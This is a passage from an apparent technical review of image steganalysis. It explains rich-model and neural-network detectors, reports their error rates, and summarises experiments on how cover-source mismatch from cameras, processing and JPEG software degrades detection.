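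Holub and colleagues used the ensemble's out-of-bag error, which doesn't need a separate test set. Each discriminant trains on a random sample that leaves out roughly a third of the images, and discriminants vote only on images they didn't train on. This guards against memorising individual images but doesn't test the detector on a new source, because the images left out still come from BOSSbase.

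Matched tests are good for comparing embedding schemes and finding their flaws. Holub and colleagues found a flaw in JPEG schemes that use the uncompressed original. These schemes tend to change coefficients that were almost halfway between two whole numbers before rounding, since rounding them the other way does little extra damage. For exact halves, the schemes calculated the damage as zero. But with the more precise version of the transform, exact halves occur mainly in four of the 64 coefficient positions, so the changes were concentrated there. JPEG feature sets that keep separate statistics for each position could detect this even at low payloads. As the payload approached zero, the detection error levelled off below 50% instead of rising to 50%, the rate for guessing. Forbidding changes to exact halves in those four positions largely solved the problem.

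The tests also need to process cover and stego images with the same software. Holub and colleagues wrote every cover and stego file with the same JPEG compressor and replaced only the coefficients, so that the classifier couldn't tell them apart by compressor. DDE Lab similarly warns that two versions of one of its older feature extractors compute the JPEG transform slightly differently. If a researcher processed the covers with one version and the stego images with the other, the error would fall for reasons unrelated to the hidden message.

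With 10,000 test images, a 20% error on BOSSbase would vary by chance by only about half a percentage point, so it measures detectability there fairly precisely. But averaging over ten splits of the same collection can't show how the error would change with different cameras or processing. Even a new photograph from one of the BOSSbase cameras comes from a different cover source if its owner keeps it at full size, because the BOSSbase images were shrunk, which makes neighbouring pixels less alike.

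A test set of 5,000 covers is also too small to measure very low false-alarm rates. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%, or 600 false alarms per million clean images.

### Why the features also respond to the source

SRM removes the scene to make the noise easier to measure. The remaining noise includes sensor grain and the effects of sharpening, denoising, resizing, compression and any embedding, which the co-occurrence tables count together.

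A noisier camera therefore causes false alarms, as it does with the likelihood-ratio test, and a smoother source can cause missed messages. Suppose the group (0, 1, −1, 0) makes up 2.0% of all groups in the training covers and 2.2% in the stego images, and the detector flags any image above 2.1%. A phone that smooths its pictures heavily might produce 1.6%, rising to 1.8% after embedding. The detector would miss every message, even though embedding raises the share by the same 0.2 percentage points as in training.

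A real detector weighs thousands of such numbers and can cancel some of this variation, as the difference A − B cancels texture. If the training set contains both quiet and noisy cameras, the discriminant will learn to rely less on features that mainly follow the camera's noise. It can only do this for variation present in the training images. Write $\mu_c'$ for the average features of covers from a new source. The average score of clean images then moves by

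$$w\cdot(\mu_c'-\mu_c),$$

while embedding in the training source moves it by $w\cdot(\mu_s-\mu_c)$. Training chooses $w$ to make the second quantity large compared with the variation among training images, and nothing in the procedure keeps the first one small. In the two-feature example, a new processing step that raised A by 2 in every picture would make all clean images look more suspicious than the stego images used in training.

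Other uses of the same features confirm that they contain plenty of information about editing and processing unrelated to steganography. *Image forgery detection based on the fusion of machine learning and block-matching* used SRM submodels to tell 1,050 genuine photographs from 450 manipulated ones. Liu and colleagues used SPAM and SRM to detect adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that cause an image-recognition network to misclassify them. Both groups trained new classifiers for these tasks, so their work doesn't show that a steganalyzer would flag the same pictures.

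A mismatch can also affect only part of a picture. Kaziakhmedov, Fridrich and Bas present evidence that a fairly small number of outlier pixels, produced when the camera takes the picture, can cause a trained detector to raise a strong false alarm. The source's average noise might look normal in such a case.

The error rates of SRM, DCTR and GFR are now mainly of historical interest. Yousfi, who wrote a doctoral dissertation in Fridrich's laboratory, describes convolutional neural networks as clearly better than rich models. SRNet, one of these networks, came from the same laboratory. The two approaches do overlap. *Recasting Residual-based Local Descriptors as Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that a network can carry out the same sequence of filtering, quantisation and counting as a rich model, and that further training can then adjust the filters that Fridrich and Kodovský designed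 by hand.

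## Matched laboratory tests of neural network detectors

A convolutional neural network learns its filters from examples, so nobody has to design the features by hand. Each filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network slides each filter across the image, multiplies the pixels under it by the weights and adds the results to produce a new image called a feature map. Later layers filter these maps again, and the last layer turns them into a score. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the correct labels and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

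Networks designed to recognise objects are a poor fit for steganalysis because they shrink their feature maps early. This saves memory and discards fine noise, which object recognition rarely needs. Many use pooling, which replaces each small neighbourhood with its average or its largest value. Suppose four neighbouring sky pixels all have the value 142, and Alice raises one to 143 and lowers another to 141. Their average is still 142, so both changes disappear. If she makes only one of these changes, the average moves by a quarter of a grey level. Averaging barely alters the scene, because it varies slowly from pixel to pixel.

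### Networks that started from SRM's filters

The first convolutional steganalyzers therefore removed most of the scene before any learned layer. According to Chaumont, Qian and colleagues proposed the first one in 2015. It began with a fixed filter taken from SRM, which predicts each pixel $x$ from the other 24 pixels in a 5 by 5 block and then subtracts $x$:

$$r=\frac{8A-6B-2C+2D-E}{12}-x$$

Each capital letter is the sum of a group of neighbours. $A$ covers the four that share an edge with the pixel, $B$ the four that touch it diagonally, $C$ the four that lie two steps away in the same row or column, $E$ the four corners of the block, and $D$ the remaining eight. On a flat patch, the prediction is exact and the output is zero. If Alice then raises the centre pixel by 1, the output there becomes −1. Qian and colleagues found that their network would not train without this filter.

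XuNet (2016) also used one fixed filter. It took absolute values after its first learned layer, since a residual of −1 is about as informative as one of 1. YeNet (2017) started with 30 SRM filters and adjusted them during training, as *Constructing feature variation coefficients to evaluate feature learning capabilities of convolutional layers* (2020) describes. YeNet also truncated large values in its early layers, as SRM does, so that strong edges couldn't dominate. Yedroudj-Net (2018) combined 30 fixed SRM filters with both absolute values and truncation.

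These networks were not much better than SRM at first. *Yedroudj-Net* (2018) compares them on BOSSbase images shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. Against S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bpp, SRM with the ensemble classifier had an error of 24.7%, and Yedroudj-Net's was about 2 percentage points lower. At 0.2 bpp, both had an error of about 37%. Without an ensemble of networks or extra training images, XuNet and YeNet sometimes did worse than SRM.

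SRM's error was higher here than the roughly 20% that Holub and colleagues measured at 0.4 bpp, probably because the images were smaller and had been shrunk further.

### SRNet

Boroumand, Chen and Fridrich dropped the fixed filters in *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019). Their network, SRNet, learns all its filters from random starting values and doesn't shrink anything in its first seven layers. For an image of 256 by 256 pixels, its twelve layers work as follows:

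| Layers | Operations in each layer | Size of the maps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | One convolution | 256 × 256 |
| 3–7 | Two convolutions and a shortcut, no pooling | 256 × 256 |
| 8–11 | Two convolutions, pooling and a shortcut | 128, 64, 32, then 16 pixels wide |
| 12 | Two convolutions, then the average of each map | 512 single numbers |

After a convolution, the network typically normalises each feature map to a standard average and spread, then replaces negative values with zero. Without this last step, called ReLU, a chain of linear filters would be equivalent to one larger filter. A final layer weights the 512 averages and combines them into the score.

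The shortcuts make such a deep network trainable. If the convolutions in a layer compute $F(x)$ from the input $x$, the output of an unpooled layer with a shortcut is

$$y=x+F(x).$$

Training adjusts early layers by passing an error signal backwards through all the later ones. If each of ten layers halved that signal, only about a thousandth of it would reach the first. The added $x$ gives the signal a direct path backwards. These shortcuts are called residual connections, hence the "Residual" in SRNet's full name, Steganalysis Residual Network. They are unrelated to the noise residuals that SRM computes.

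By the end of layer 7, each value depends on a window of 25 by 25 pixels, while the largest SRM filters cover 5 by 5, so the network can compare a possible change with much more of its surroundings. *Deep Learning for Image Steganography and Steganalysis* (Yousfi, 2022) shows that the outputs of layer 7 resemble noise residuals and edge maps, although nobody programmed the network to compute either. Pooling does less damage after layer 7 because the maps can hold measures of how suspicious a patch is, which reinforce each other when averaged, whereas raw changes of +1 and −1 cancel.

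The full-size layers take a lot of memory, so the designers limited them to 16 maps to fit them on a graphics card. These layers also seem essential for detection. *STD-NET* (2022) reports that researchers could shrink SRNet's later layers aggressively with little loss of accuracy, but not its unpooled front layers. The front layers are useful for other faint signals too. *Device (In)Dependence of Deep Learning-based Image Age Approximation* (2024) uses SRNet to estimate when a photograph was taken from weak traces in its noise, so the same architecture can evidently learn traces of the source.

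Without SRM's filters to start from, training is harder, and Chaumont puts the need at more than 15,000 pairs of cover and stego images. Three techniques help:

- **Pairs.** The training algorithm adjusts the weights after each small batch of images. Every batch contains covers together with their own stego versions, so differences between scenes largely cancel.
- **Easy payloads first.** The network first learns to detect 0.4 bpp. Its weights then become the starting point for training on other payloads. At a low payload, a network with random weights gets very little guidance from its mistakes.
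- **Rotations and mirror images.** Turning each training image in steps of 90 degrees, with and without mirroring, gives eight versions of it.

### Errors compared with hand-designed features

For S-UNIWARD at 0.4 bpp, SRNet's original accuracy was 89.77%, an error of about 10%. An independent programmer reached 89.43% with *Pytorch implementation of SRNet*. SRM's error on images of the same size was 24.7%, more than twice as high. The comparison somewhat favours SRNet because it also trained on photographs from a second collection, BOWS2, and more examples usually help a network. Chaumont estimates that networks of this period needed about 5,000 pairs to match SRM and would probably keep improving until they had more than a million images.

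Networks gained even more on JPEG images. For J-UNIWARD at 0.4 bpnzAC on BOSSbase, *JPEG Steganalysis Based on DenseNet* (2017) reports errors of 17.8% for a version of GFR that takes likely change locations into account, 14.2% for a JPEG version of XuNet, and 10.8% for the paper's own network. Yousfi later compared SRNet with DCTR on BOSSbase and BOWS2 images, using 14 JPEG quantisation tables and training a separate detector for each table. Against J-UNIWARD at 0.4 bpnzAC, SRNet's total error ranged from 4% to 13%, and DCTR's from 24% to 38%.

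One exception was nsF5, an older scheme that moves JPEG coefficients towards zero. At quality factor 100 and 0.2 bpnzAC, SRNet had a total error of 13.9%, compared with 4.2% for JRM, a hand-designed feature set that counts coefficient values. SRNet works on decompressed pixels, where a distorted count of 1s and 2s among the coefficients is hard to recognise. At quality factor 85, the two detectors were about equal.

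Yousfi closed the gap by adding a small second network with a different input. This input has one map for each coefficient size from 0 up to a limit, with a 1 wherever that size occurs and a 0 elsewhere. The average of each map is the share of coefficients with that size, so the network can learn to count them. The combined detector had an error of 2.0%. SRNet's original weakness on nsF5 was therefore due to how it received the data, and more training images of the same kind might not have fixed it.

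### Networks pretrained on ordinary pictures

Around 2020, leading entrants in the ALASKA2 steganalysis contest returned to object-recognition networks. They took networks already trained on ImageNet (about 1.3 million labelled pictures), replaced the final layer, and trained the whole network further on cover and stego images. Many chose EfficientNet, a family of networks numbered from B0 upwards in order of size.

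Yousfi tested this approach on 75,000 ALASKA2 covers and their stego versions, made with J-UNIWARD, J-MiPOD and UERD at an average payload of 0.4 bpnzAC. The contest's score is based on the share of stego images a detector finds at every possible false-alarm rate, with double weight for the part of the curve where that share is below 40%. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.59.

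SRNet scored 0.893 after the usual training on pairs. Further training without pairs raised this to 0.923, although some of the gain may have come from training longer. Yousfi suspects that pairs help at the start but later interfere with normalisation, which works best when the images in a batch are independent. EfficientNet-B4 scored 0.933 and the much larger B7 scored 0.939. A single EfficientNet could handle all three JPEG quality factors in the dataset, whereas SRNet did better with a separate version for each.

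Yousfi conjectures that pretraining helps because ImageNet's textures and noise are so varied. Content-adaptive schemes hide their changes in texture, so a network that already recognises textures has less to learn about where changes are likely. This would also explain why the advantage seemed to shrink with more steganalysis images.

These networks still shrank their maps in the first layer. They did this with a stride of 2, which means that the filter moves two pixels at a time and produces a map half as wide and half as high. In a separate set of tests, Yousfi removed this first reduction, along with the early pooling in SE-ResNet18, another pretrained network:

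| Network | Score as designed | Score without early shrinking | Multiplications per image, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.926 | 0.928 | 2 → 8 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.927 | 0.944 | 8 → 32 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.930 | 0.946 | 18 → 70 |
| SE-ResNet18 | 0.877 | 0.942 | 10 → 145 |

Another test separated the effect of averaging from the loss of resolution. MixNet-S, a similar pretrained network, scored 0.921 with a stride of 2 and 0.935 without it. When Yousfi replaced the stride with average pooling, which also halved the maps, the score fell to 0.845. The maps were the same size as in the original design, so most of the drop came from averaging. A filter with a stride of 2 can still learn to measure differences between neighbouring pixels.

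The ranking of the networks also depended on the covers. On BOSSbase and BOWS2 images with J-UNIWARD at 0.4 bpnzAC, SRNet scored 0.963 and the unmodified EfficientNet-B4 scored 0.953. Yousfi first attributed results like this to the amount of training data. But after processing the raw ALASKA2 photographs in the same way as BOSSbase, Yousfi again found the unmodified EfficientNet behind SRNet on most schemes. Shrinking an image strongly packs more fine detail into each pixel, so early downsampling discards more. Without the first stride, EfficientNet-B4 scored 0.970 on the BOSSbase and BOWS2 images and overtook SRNet.

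Even these detectors miss many messages when false alarms must be fairly rare. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an EfficientNet-B4 missed 42% of ALASKA2 images carrying J-UNIWARD messages at 0.5 bpnzAC, and 77% at 0.2 bpnzAC.

### What the networks respond to

Rich models count residuals over the whole image, so a few very odd blocks hardly affect the totals. Yousfi suspected that networks could exploit such blocks and tested this on J-MiPOD at 0.5 bpnzAC. For each stego image, an attribution method estimated how much each of the 1,024 blocks contributed to EfficientNet-B4's score. Yousfi then undid the embedding changes in only the three most influential blocks. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the network's missed-detection rate rose from 39% to 50%. A detector using DCTR features missed about 70% before and 68% after.

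The influential blocks often contained a high-frequency coefficient that J-MiPOD had changed from 0 to 1 or −1. This adds a faint ripple to a patch that would otherwise have none. In some images, copying one such block into the clean cover was enough to make the network flag it. J-UNIWARD produced far fewer such blocks, and on its images the network seemed to add up weak evidence from most of the image, much as a rich model does.

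A network can also rely on regularities that come from the cover source. Lorch and Böhme (2024), in *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait*, trained an EfficientNet-B0 on 512 by 512 pixel ALASKA2 images at JPEG quality factor 75, with J-UNIWARD messages at 0.4 bpnzAC. It classified 91% of the test images correctly, but only 78% after they rotated the same images by 90 degrees. The rotation moves pixels without changing their values, so any hidden changes were still there.

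The false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 37%. If covers and stego images were equally common in the test, the accuracies imply that the missed-detection rate fell from about 10% to about 7%. The detector therefore found at least as many messages as before, but it misclassified many rotated covers as stego images. A different threshold might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but a warden would first have to notice the problem.

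Lorch and Böhme trace the drop mainly to the JPEG quantisation table. The standard table treats horizontal and vertical detail differently. For example, one coarse horizontal pattern has a quantisation step of 10, and its vertical counterpart has a step of 14. Compression therefore leaves different noise in the two directions, and J-UNIWARD tends to make more changes where the steps are smaller. The network had learned what covers and embedding changes look like under one orientation of this table.

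They compared three ways of training the detector:

| Training images | Accuracy on upright test images | Accuracy on rotated test images |
|---|---|---|
| Not rotated | 88.4% | 80.1% |
| Covers rotated before compression | 91.1% | 78.0% |
| Images rotated after decompression | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The detector that reached 91% had trained on scenes in all four orientations, but the compression traces in those images always had the same orientation. Its performance is therefore unlikely to have dropped because of unfamiliar scenes, such as those with a vertical horizon. Rotating the training images after decompression also rotated the compression traces, which removed the weakness.

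A further test used an artificial quantisation table with a much stronger difference between the two directions but was otherwise identical. Without rotated training images, accuracy fell from 89% on upright images to 49% on rotated ones, no better than guessing. With images rotated after decompression, accuracy was still 87%. Lorch and Böhme tested only one network design on one dataset, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

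The direction of the scene had a smaller effect, which also appeared with hand-designed features. Lorch and Böhme found that BOSSbase has more images with mostly horizontal edges than with mostly vertical ones, partly because it includes many seascapes. With a symmetrical quantisation table, a GFR detector trained on BOSSbase was 89.9% accurate on test images with mostly horizontal edges and 88.8% on those with mostly vertical edges.

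An ordinary matched test would not have revealed the dependence on compression, because its training and test images are all compressed the same way and in the same direction. It would even have given the higher score to the more fragile detector, which was 1.4 percentage points more accurate on upright images than the one that handled both orientations.

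## Controlled mismatch experiments on camera images

Researchers measure how much a detector depends on its cover source by training it on images from one source and testing it on images from another. In the most informative experiments, the two sources differ in only one respect, such as the camera, sharpening or compression, so any extra errors must come from that difference.

### Intrinsic difficulty, source inconsistency and regret

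Some sources are hard even without mismatch, so a high error on unfamiliar images doesn't prove that mismatch caused it. Mallet and colleagues separate the two effects. Write $\epsilon_{XY}$ for a detector's error when it trains on source $X$ and then classifies images from source $Y$. This is the source inconsistency. The intrinsic difficulty of $Y$ is $\epsilon_{YY}$, the error when the detector trains and is tested on the same source. The regret is the difference:

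$$R_{XY}=\epsilon_{XY}-\epsilon_{YY}$$

It is the price the warden pays for not having trained on $Y$. The review illustrates this with two sources:

| Trained on | Error on X | Error on Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Y | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The highest error is 0.38, for the detector trained on X and tested on Y. But Y is a hard source, and even a detector trained on it has an error of 0.35, so the regret is only 0.03. The detector trained on Y and tested on X has an error of 0.33, compared with 0.20 for one trained on X, so the regret is 0.13.

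Reading along a row instead of down a column gives the cover-source generalisation error, which compares one detector's performance on two sources. The detector trained on Y has an error of 0.35 on Y and 0.33 on X. A warden who watched only this detector would see a slight improvement on the unfamiliar images and might not realise that the right training set would have prevented more than a third of the errors on them.

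### Why unfamiliar covers can look like stego images

Suppose two features describe every image. Covers from the training source lie near (0, 0), and embedding adds 1 to the first feature, so stego images lie near (1, 0). Detector A flags an image if its first feature exceeds 0.5. Detector B flags it if the sum of both features exceeds 0.5. Both work perfectly on the training source, but not on others:

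| Source | Covers | Stego images | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | All correct | All correct |
| Second | (0, 3) | (1, 3) | All correct | Flags everything |
| Third | (4, 0) | (5, 0) | Flags everything | Flags everything |
| Fourth | (−4, 0) | (−3, 0) | Flags nothing | Flags nothing |

The other sources are 3 or 4 units from the training source, while embedding moves an image by only 1, much as Mallet and colleagues report for real photographs. A clean image from an unfamiliar source can therefore fall well inside the region the detector classifies as stego. The second source also shows that regret is always specific to a detector, because the mismatch is the same for A and B but only B performs worse.

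This picture assumes that embedding moves images from every source in roughly the same direction and by the same amount, which researchers call the shift hypothesis. If this fully explained the mismatch, a new threshold would often solve the problem. For example, Detector A would be perfect on the third source with a threshold of 4.5. The total error already accounts for this because it uses the threshold that works best on the test images. A large regret in total error therefore means that the detector no longer ranks stego images above covers. A warden without labelled examples from the new source would have to keep the old threshold and could do even worse.

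The shift hypothesis also fails in some cases. *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2022) reports the errors for two sources that differ only in how strongly the software removed noise. The experiment used DCTR features, a linear classifier and large messages hidden with UERD, a content-adaptive JPEG scheme.

| Trained on | Error without denoising | Error with maximum denoising |
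|---|---|---|
| No denoising | 5% | 77% |
| Maximum denoising | 48% | 0.18% |

An error of 77% is far worse than guessing. The detector must have flagged covers more often than stego images, by 54 percentage points, so embedding must have shifted the scores of most denoised images in the opposite direction to that seen in training. If denoising had only moved all the images across the threshold together, the error would have been 50%.

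### Mismatch in the hiding method

The hiding method or payload can also differ from the one used in training. Chaumont calls this stego-mismatch, and Mallet and colleagues propose calling it stego-scheme mismatch. In the two-feature example, a scheme that adds 1 to the second feature instead of the first would produce stego images at (0, 1). Detector A would miss all of these images, but detector B would still detect them. Both detectors would miss a small payload that moved images only to (0.4, 0).

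Scheme mismatch, unlike cover-source mismatch, leaves the distribution of covers unchanged, so the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold doesn't change. According to the review, scheme mismatch matters more for low payloads and for schemes that are harder to detect. At the maximum payload, even a content-adaptive scheme has to use every pixel, so the differences between pixel schemes disappear. The experiments below avoid scheme mismatch by using the same scheme and payload in training and testing.

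### Changing the camera, the settings and the processing

*The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, by Giboulot, Bas and colleagues, dates the first documented case of the problem to 2006, when a detector trained on one camera's photographs did far worse on another's. Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues then studied the possible causes more systematically in *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis* (2020), using hand-designed features and several hiding schemes. In one case, changing the camera raised the error from 15% to the level of guessing. The ISO setting, which controls how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's signal, had a moderate effect, while aperture and exposure time had little.

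Another experiment used three raw-conversion programs, at very simple settings, to develop images that contained only artificial random noise. The correlation between two of the JPEG coefficients was almost opposite in different programs. The content and the original noise were the same, so the software alone created a different cover source.

Noise in neighbouring sensor pixels is nearly independent. A smoothing filter mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so nearby pixels share some noise and their residuals become positively correlated. A sharpening filter subtracts part of each neighbour, which makes the correlation negative. In *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation* (CSM stands for cover-source mismatch), Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026) applied one small filter of each type before compression. A detector trained on unfiltered images with the same JPEG quantisation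 table had a regret of 50 percentage points on the smoothed images and 27 on the sharpened ones.

The deep-network study by Giboulot and colleagues repeated the earlier design with EfficientNet-B3. Each source had 10,000 covers of 264 by 264 pixels and their stego versions, with J-UNIWARD messages at 0.3 bits per coefficient. The network trained on 70% of each set. The table gives the results for five cameras whose raw files went through the same software. The diagonal shows the intrinsic difficulty in percent, and the other numbers are regrets in percentage points. (The study itself calls these regrets "source inconsistency".)

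| Trained on | Canon 500D | Lumix GM1 | HTC A9 | iPad Pro | Nikon D610 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon 500D | 16.8% | +27.9 | +18.9 | +18.1 | +13.0 |
| Lumix GM1 | +15.2 | 6.0% | +9.4 | +5.1 | +1.1 |
| HTC A9 | +5.5 | +10.1 | 10.5% | +7.4 | +9.0 |
| iPad Pro | +5.4 | +4.5 | +7.8 | 10.2% | +3.5 |
| Nikon D610 | +27.5 | +16.1 | +26.4 | +23.7 | 1.6% |

Regret between two cameras can be very asymmetric. The Nikon's photographs are nearly free of noise, and a network trained on the Lumix classified them almost as well as one trained on the Nikon itself, but a network trained on the Nikon and tested on the Lumix had a regret of 16.1 points. A network that has only seen very clean images can probably rely on clues that disappear in ordinary noise. Training on noisy images can also work poorly. The network trained on the Canon photographs, which were taken at ISO 1600 and were the hardest set,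 did badly on every other camera.

These cameras also differed in their ISO settings, so the table doesn't show the effect of the sensor alone. To isolate the effect of ISO, the researchers used photographs of the same scenes from a single Leica camera. Across two collections, regrets between ISO settings were at most 9.7 points. One was −1.8, meaning a network trained at ISO 1250 did slightly better on ISO 1000 images than one trained at ISO 1000. Differences of a point or two may therefore be due to chance in training.

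Processing had much larger effects. The researchers took raw files from a single camera at a fixed ISO setting and varied the sharpening, the denoising and the demosaicking, which fills in the colours that each sensor pixel didn't record. Bilinear interpolation is a very simple way to do this, and PPG is a somewhat better one. These are some of the results for the Canon, in the same format:

| Trained on | Bilinear | PPG | Soft denoising | Hard denoising |
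|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 0.1% | +48.0 | +45.2 | +34.2 |
| PPG | +30.0 | 1.5% | +40.1 | +38.1 |
| Soft denoising | +13.7 | +28.9 | 2.3% | +4.2 |
| Hard denoising | +5.6 | +48.5 | +30.6 | 0.1% |

A network that was almost perfect on bilinear images did no better than chance on PPG images, although the scenes, the camera and the rest of the processing were the same. Some networks trained on heavily sharpened images had even larger regrets, up to 49.7 points. But on most cameras, training on those images had failed to converge, so these networks couldn't detect messages in their own source either, and their results are weak evidence about mismatch.

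The same processing steps had a much smaller effect on the Nikon. The network trained on bilinear images had a regret of up to 20.9 points, but no other network trained on a single pipeline had a regret above 8.4 points on another. The Nikon's low-noise sensor probably leaves less noise for the later steps to reshape. The size of a processing effect depends on the camera, so a single number for the effect of denoising would be misleading.

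The last experiment compared smooth and textured scenes from one Sony camera, each processed with either soft sharpening or soft denoising. When only the scene type was mismatched, regrets ranged from 1.3 to 12.5 points. Mismatched processing caused regrets of 13.4 and 31.6 points on textured scenes, and 0.8 and 11.2 points on smooth ones. Processing therefore mattered more overall, but content mattered too. Training on textured scenes also carried over to smooth ones better than the reverse, which agrees with earlier work cited in Mallet's review.

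### The warden's own JPEG software

Even two versions of the same JPEG library can cause a mismatch. In *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation on the Cover-Source Mismatch Error*, Beneš, Hofer and Böhme compared versions 6b and 7 of libjpeg, the reference software for the format. Alice uses the library to create covers and stego images, and the warden uses it to decompress the images and calculate their features. The researchers varied Alice's version and the warden's version independently, in both training and testing, which gave 16 combinations.

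They used 10,000 colour images from ALASKA2 and J-UNIWARD at 0.4 bpnzAC. The detector was an ensemble classifier with features from both pixels and JPEG coefficients. Alice's version made almost no difference. The warden's version mattered a great deal:

| Warden's version in training | Warden's version in testing | False alarms | Misses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6b | 6b | 29% | 29% | 29% |
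| 6b | 7 | 44% | 13% | 29% |
| 7 | 7 | 31% | 30% | 30% |
| 7 | 6b | 31% | 70% | 50% |

In the second row, false alarms rose from 29% to 44%, although the average alone makes the change look harmless. This increase would make the detector much worse for screening mostly innocent images. In the last row, the detector flagged about 30% of both covers and stego images, so it did no better than chance at telling them apart.

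The warden can avoid this problem by using one version throughout. The study tested only one scheme, payload and detector, with two versions chosen because their outputs differ most. The detector also had a much lower error on its training images than on new ones, and Beneš and colleagues note that such overfitting can make a detector more sensitive to mismatch.

### Which steps matter most

To compare causes across studies, Mallet and colleagues searched Google Scholar and the computer-science index DBLP, took the first 50 results, and followed references and citations until they found no more relevant papers. They collected 102. Only five provided numbers that they could use to compare causes. Because these studies used different detectors and payloads, the review divides each regret by the intrinsic difficulty of the test source:

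$$\text{relative regret}=\frac{\epsilon_{XY}-\epsilon_{YY}}{\epsilon_{YY}}$$

It then averages the results for six categories: content, device, colour processing, filtering, resizing and JPEG compression. JPEG compression had the largest effect, and later steps generally had more effect than earlier ones, plausibly because each step reshapes the noise left by earlier steps. Resizing by resampling is a strong cause of mismatch because it calculates new pixel values from old ones. Cropping leaves the remaining values unchanged, although it can shift the 8 by 8 grid of a JPEG image.

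The order is more trustworthy than the exact sizes, because relative regret becomes very large when the intrinsic difficulty is close to zero. In the deep-network experiments, which were not among the five studies, a regret of 34.1 points on the Canon's bilinear images gave a relative regret of 341 because the intrinsic difficulty was 0.1%. On the ordinary Canon images, a regret of 27.5 points gave a relative regret of only 1.6. According to the review, colour processing ranks high partly because one of the studies reported very low errors.

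Experiments also give conflicting results on how much demosaicking matters. In a 2022 study, Abecidan and colleagues developed photographs from one Canon camera in 243 ways, combining three settings for each of five operations. Denoising, downsampling and sharpening after resizing distinguished sources the most, while demosaicking mattered much less. Yet switching from bilinear to PPG demosaicking alone made the network in the table above fail. Abecidan and colleagues applied several operations after demosaicking, often including downsampling, which may have removed much of the difference. The choice of demosaicking algorithms may also have mattered.

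### Predicting regret without labels

A warden can't calculate regret for a suspect's images without knowing which are stego images. Researchers therefore look for a distance between sources that predicts regret. *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis* (Abecidan, Itier and colleagues, 2023) tested three such distances on 1,000 pipelines that varied in denoising, downsampling and sharpening.

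The simplest is the distance between the average features of two sources. A large distance usually meant a large regret, but a small one didn't guarantee a small regret. The same was true of maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the whole distributions. The best predictor compared the main directions in which the features of each source vary:

$$d=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sin^2\theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets of directions, and $m$ is the number of directions in the smaller set. The value is 0 if the directions coincide and 1 if they are all perpendicular. Choosing a training source for each target by this measure led to a regret above 5 points for at most 2% of targets, compared with 14% to 20% when using the distance between averages. A classifier learns to cancel variation it sees in training, so it makes sense that variation in a new direction does more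 damage.

All three distances have the same value in both directions, but regret can differ greatly between one direction and the other. Mallet, Cogranne and Bas (2024), in *Linking Intrinsic Difficulty and Regret to Properties of Multivariate Gaussians*, avoid this limitation with a modified Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can depend on the order of the sources. They model the noise in an image as a multivariate Gaussian. The determinant of its covariance matrix, which measures how widely the noise spreads, predicts intrinsic difficulty, and the divergence between the noise of two sources predicts regret. Both predictions correlated very highly with measured values on sources designed for the test.

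### Are neural networks more robust than features?

An early paper, *Deep learning is a good steganalysis tool when embedding key is reused* (2015), reported that a convolutional network kept its accuracy on photographs from cameras absent from its training set, while a rich model did not. But the experiment used the same embedding key for every image, so the changes tended to fall in the same places, which gave the network a clue that probably depended little on the camera.

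The EfficientNet results show that a network trained on one source can fail completely on another, just as a feature-based detector can. But networks seem to benefit more from varied training data than feature-based detectors do. When Giboulot and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of the five cameras, without increasing the number of images, the regret on each camera was at most 3.6 points. With mixtures of processing pipelines, it was at most 6.0 points. In their 2020 work, hand-designed features needed many more training images to get a similar benefit. The two studies didn't run both detectors on the same images, so they don't show how large the networks' advantage is.

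Every mixture also contained images from the source used for testing. Results on images from outside the laboratory were less encouraging. In 2022, Abecidan and colleagues took a network pretrained for steganalysis and trained it further on different collections. Training on one of three laboratory collections and testing on another caused regrets of 1 to 6 points. Networks trained on those collections had regrets of 16 to 19 points on Flickr photographs, even though the researchers had chosen similar Canon cameras.

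### Why one-step experiments can't cover every source

Changing one step at a time shows that the step can cause mismatch on its own, but not how steps combine. Resampling and sharpening, for example, influence each other, and the order of operations may matter too. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. The 243 pipelines from one camera give 58,806 ordered pairs of different training and test sources, and the 1,000 pipelines in the later study give 999,000. Real pipelines also include phone software and editing programs whose steps the warden may not know. Alice can exploit this by choosing a source that the warden is unlikely to have trained on.

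The warden can at least identify one of the strongest causes of mismatch, the quantisation tables, because every JPEG file contains them. In their 2026 study, Abecidan and colleagues tested how much matching these tables helps. They found three Flickr users who had each shared thousands of pictures from a single camera with the same quantisation tables. Detectors trained on the same user's pictures had errors of 1% to 3%. A detector trained on ALASKA photographs compressed with the same tables but not otherwise processed had regrets of 30 to 45 points.

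Using known pipelines helped in some cases. The researchers assigned each image to the most similar of eight sources that represented the earlier grid of 1,000, then used the detector trained on that source. This eliminated the regret for the user with a Nikon but left 35 points for the user with a Canon.

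## Contests and benchmarks with unfamiliar images

In the controlled experiments, the same researchers chose the detector and the test images. In a contest, the organisers withhold the correct answers, and teams from different laboratories compete to find the hidden messages.

### BOSS

The first international steganalysis contest, BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System), ran from September 2010 to January 2011. Entrants had to decide which test images carried a message hidden with HUGO. For training, the organisers provided images they had made from raw camera files with a single script. The test set also included pictures that a camera had saved directly as JPEG files. Mallet and colleagues report that every competitor did much worse on those pictures. They say that researchers first clearly recognised how serious cover-source mismatch is with this contest.

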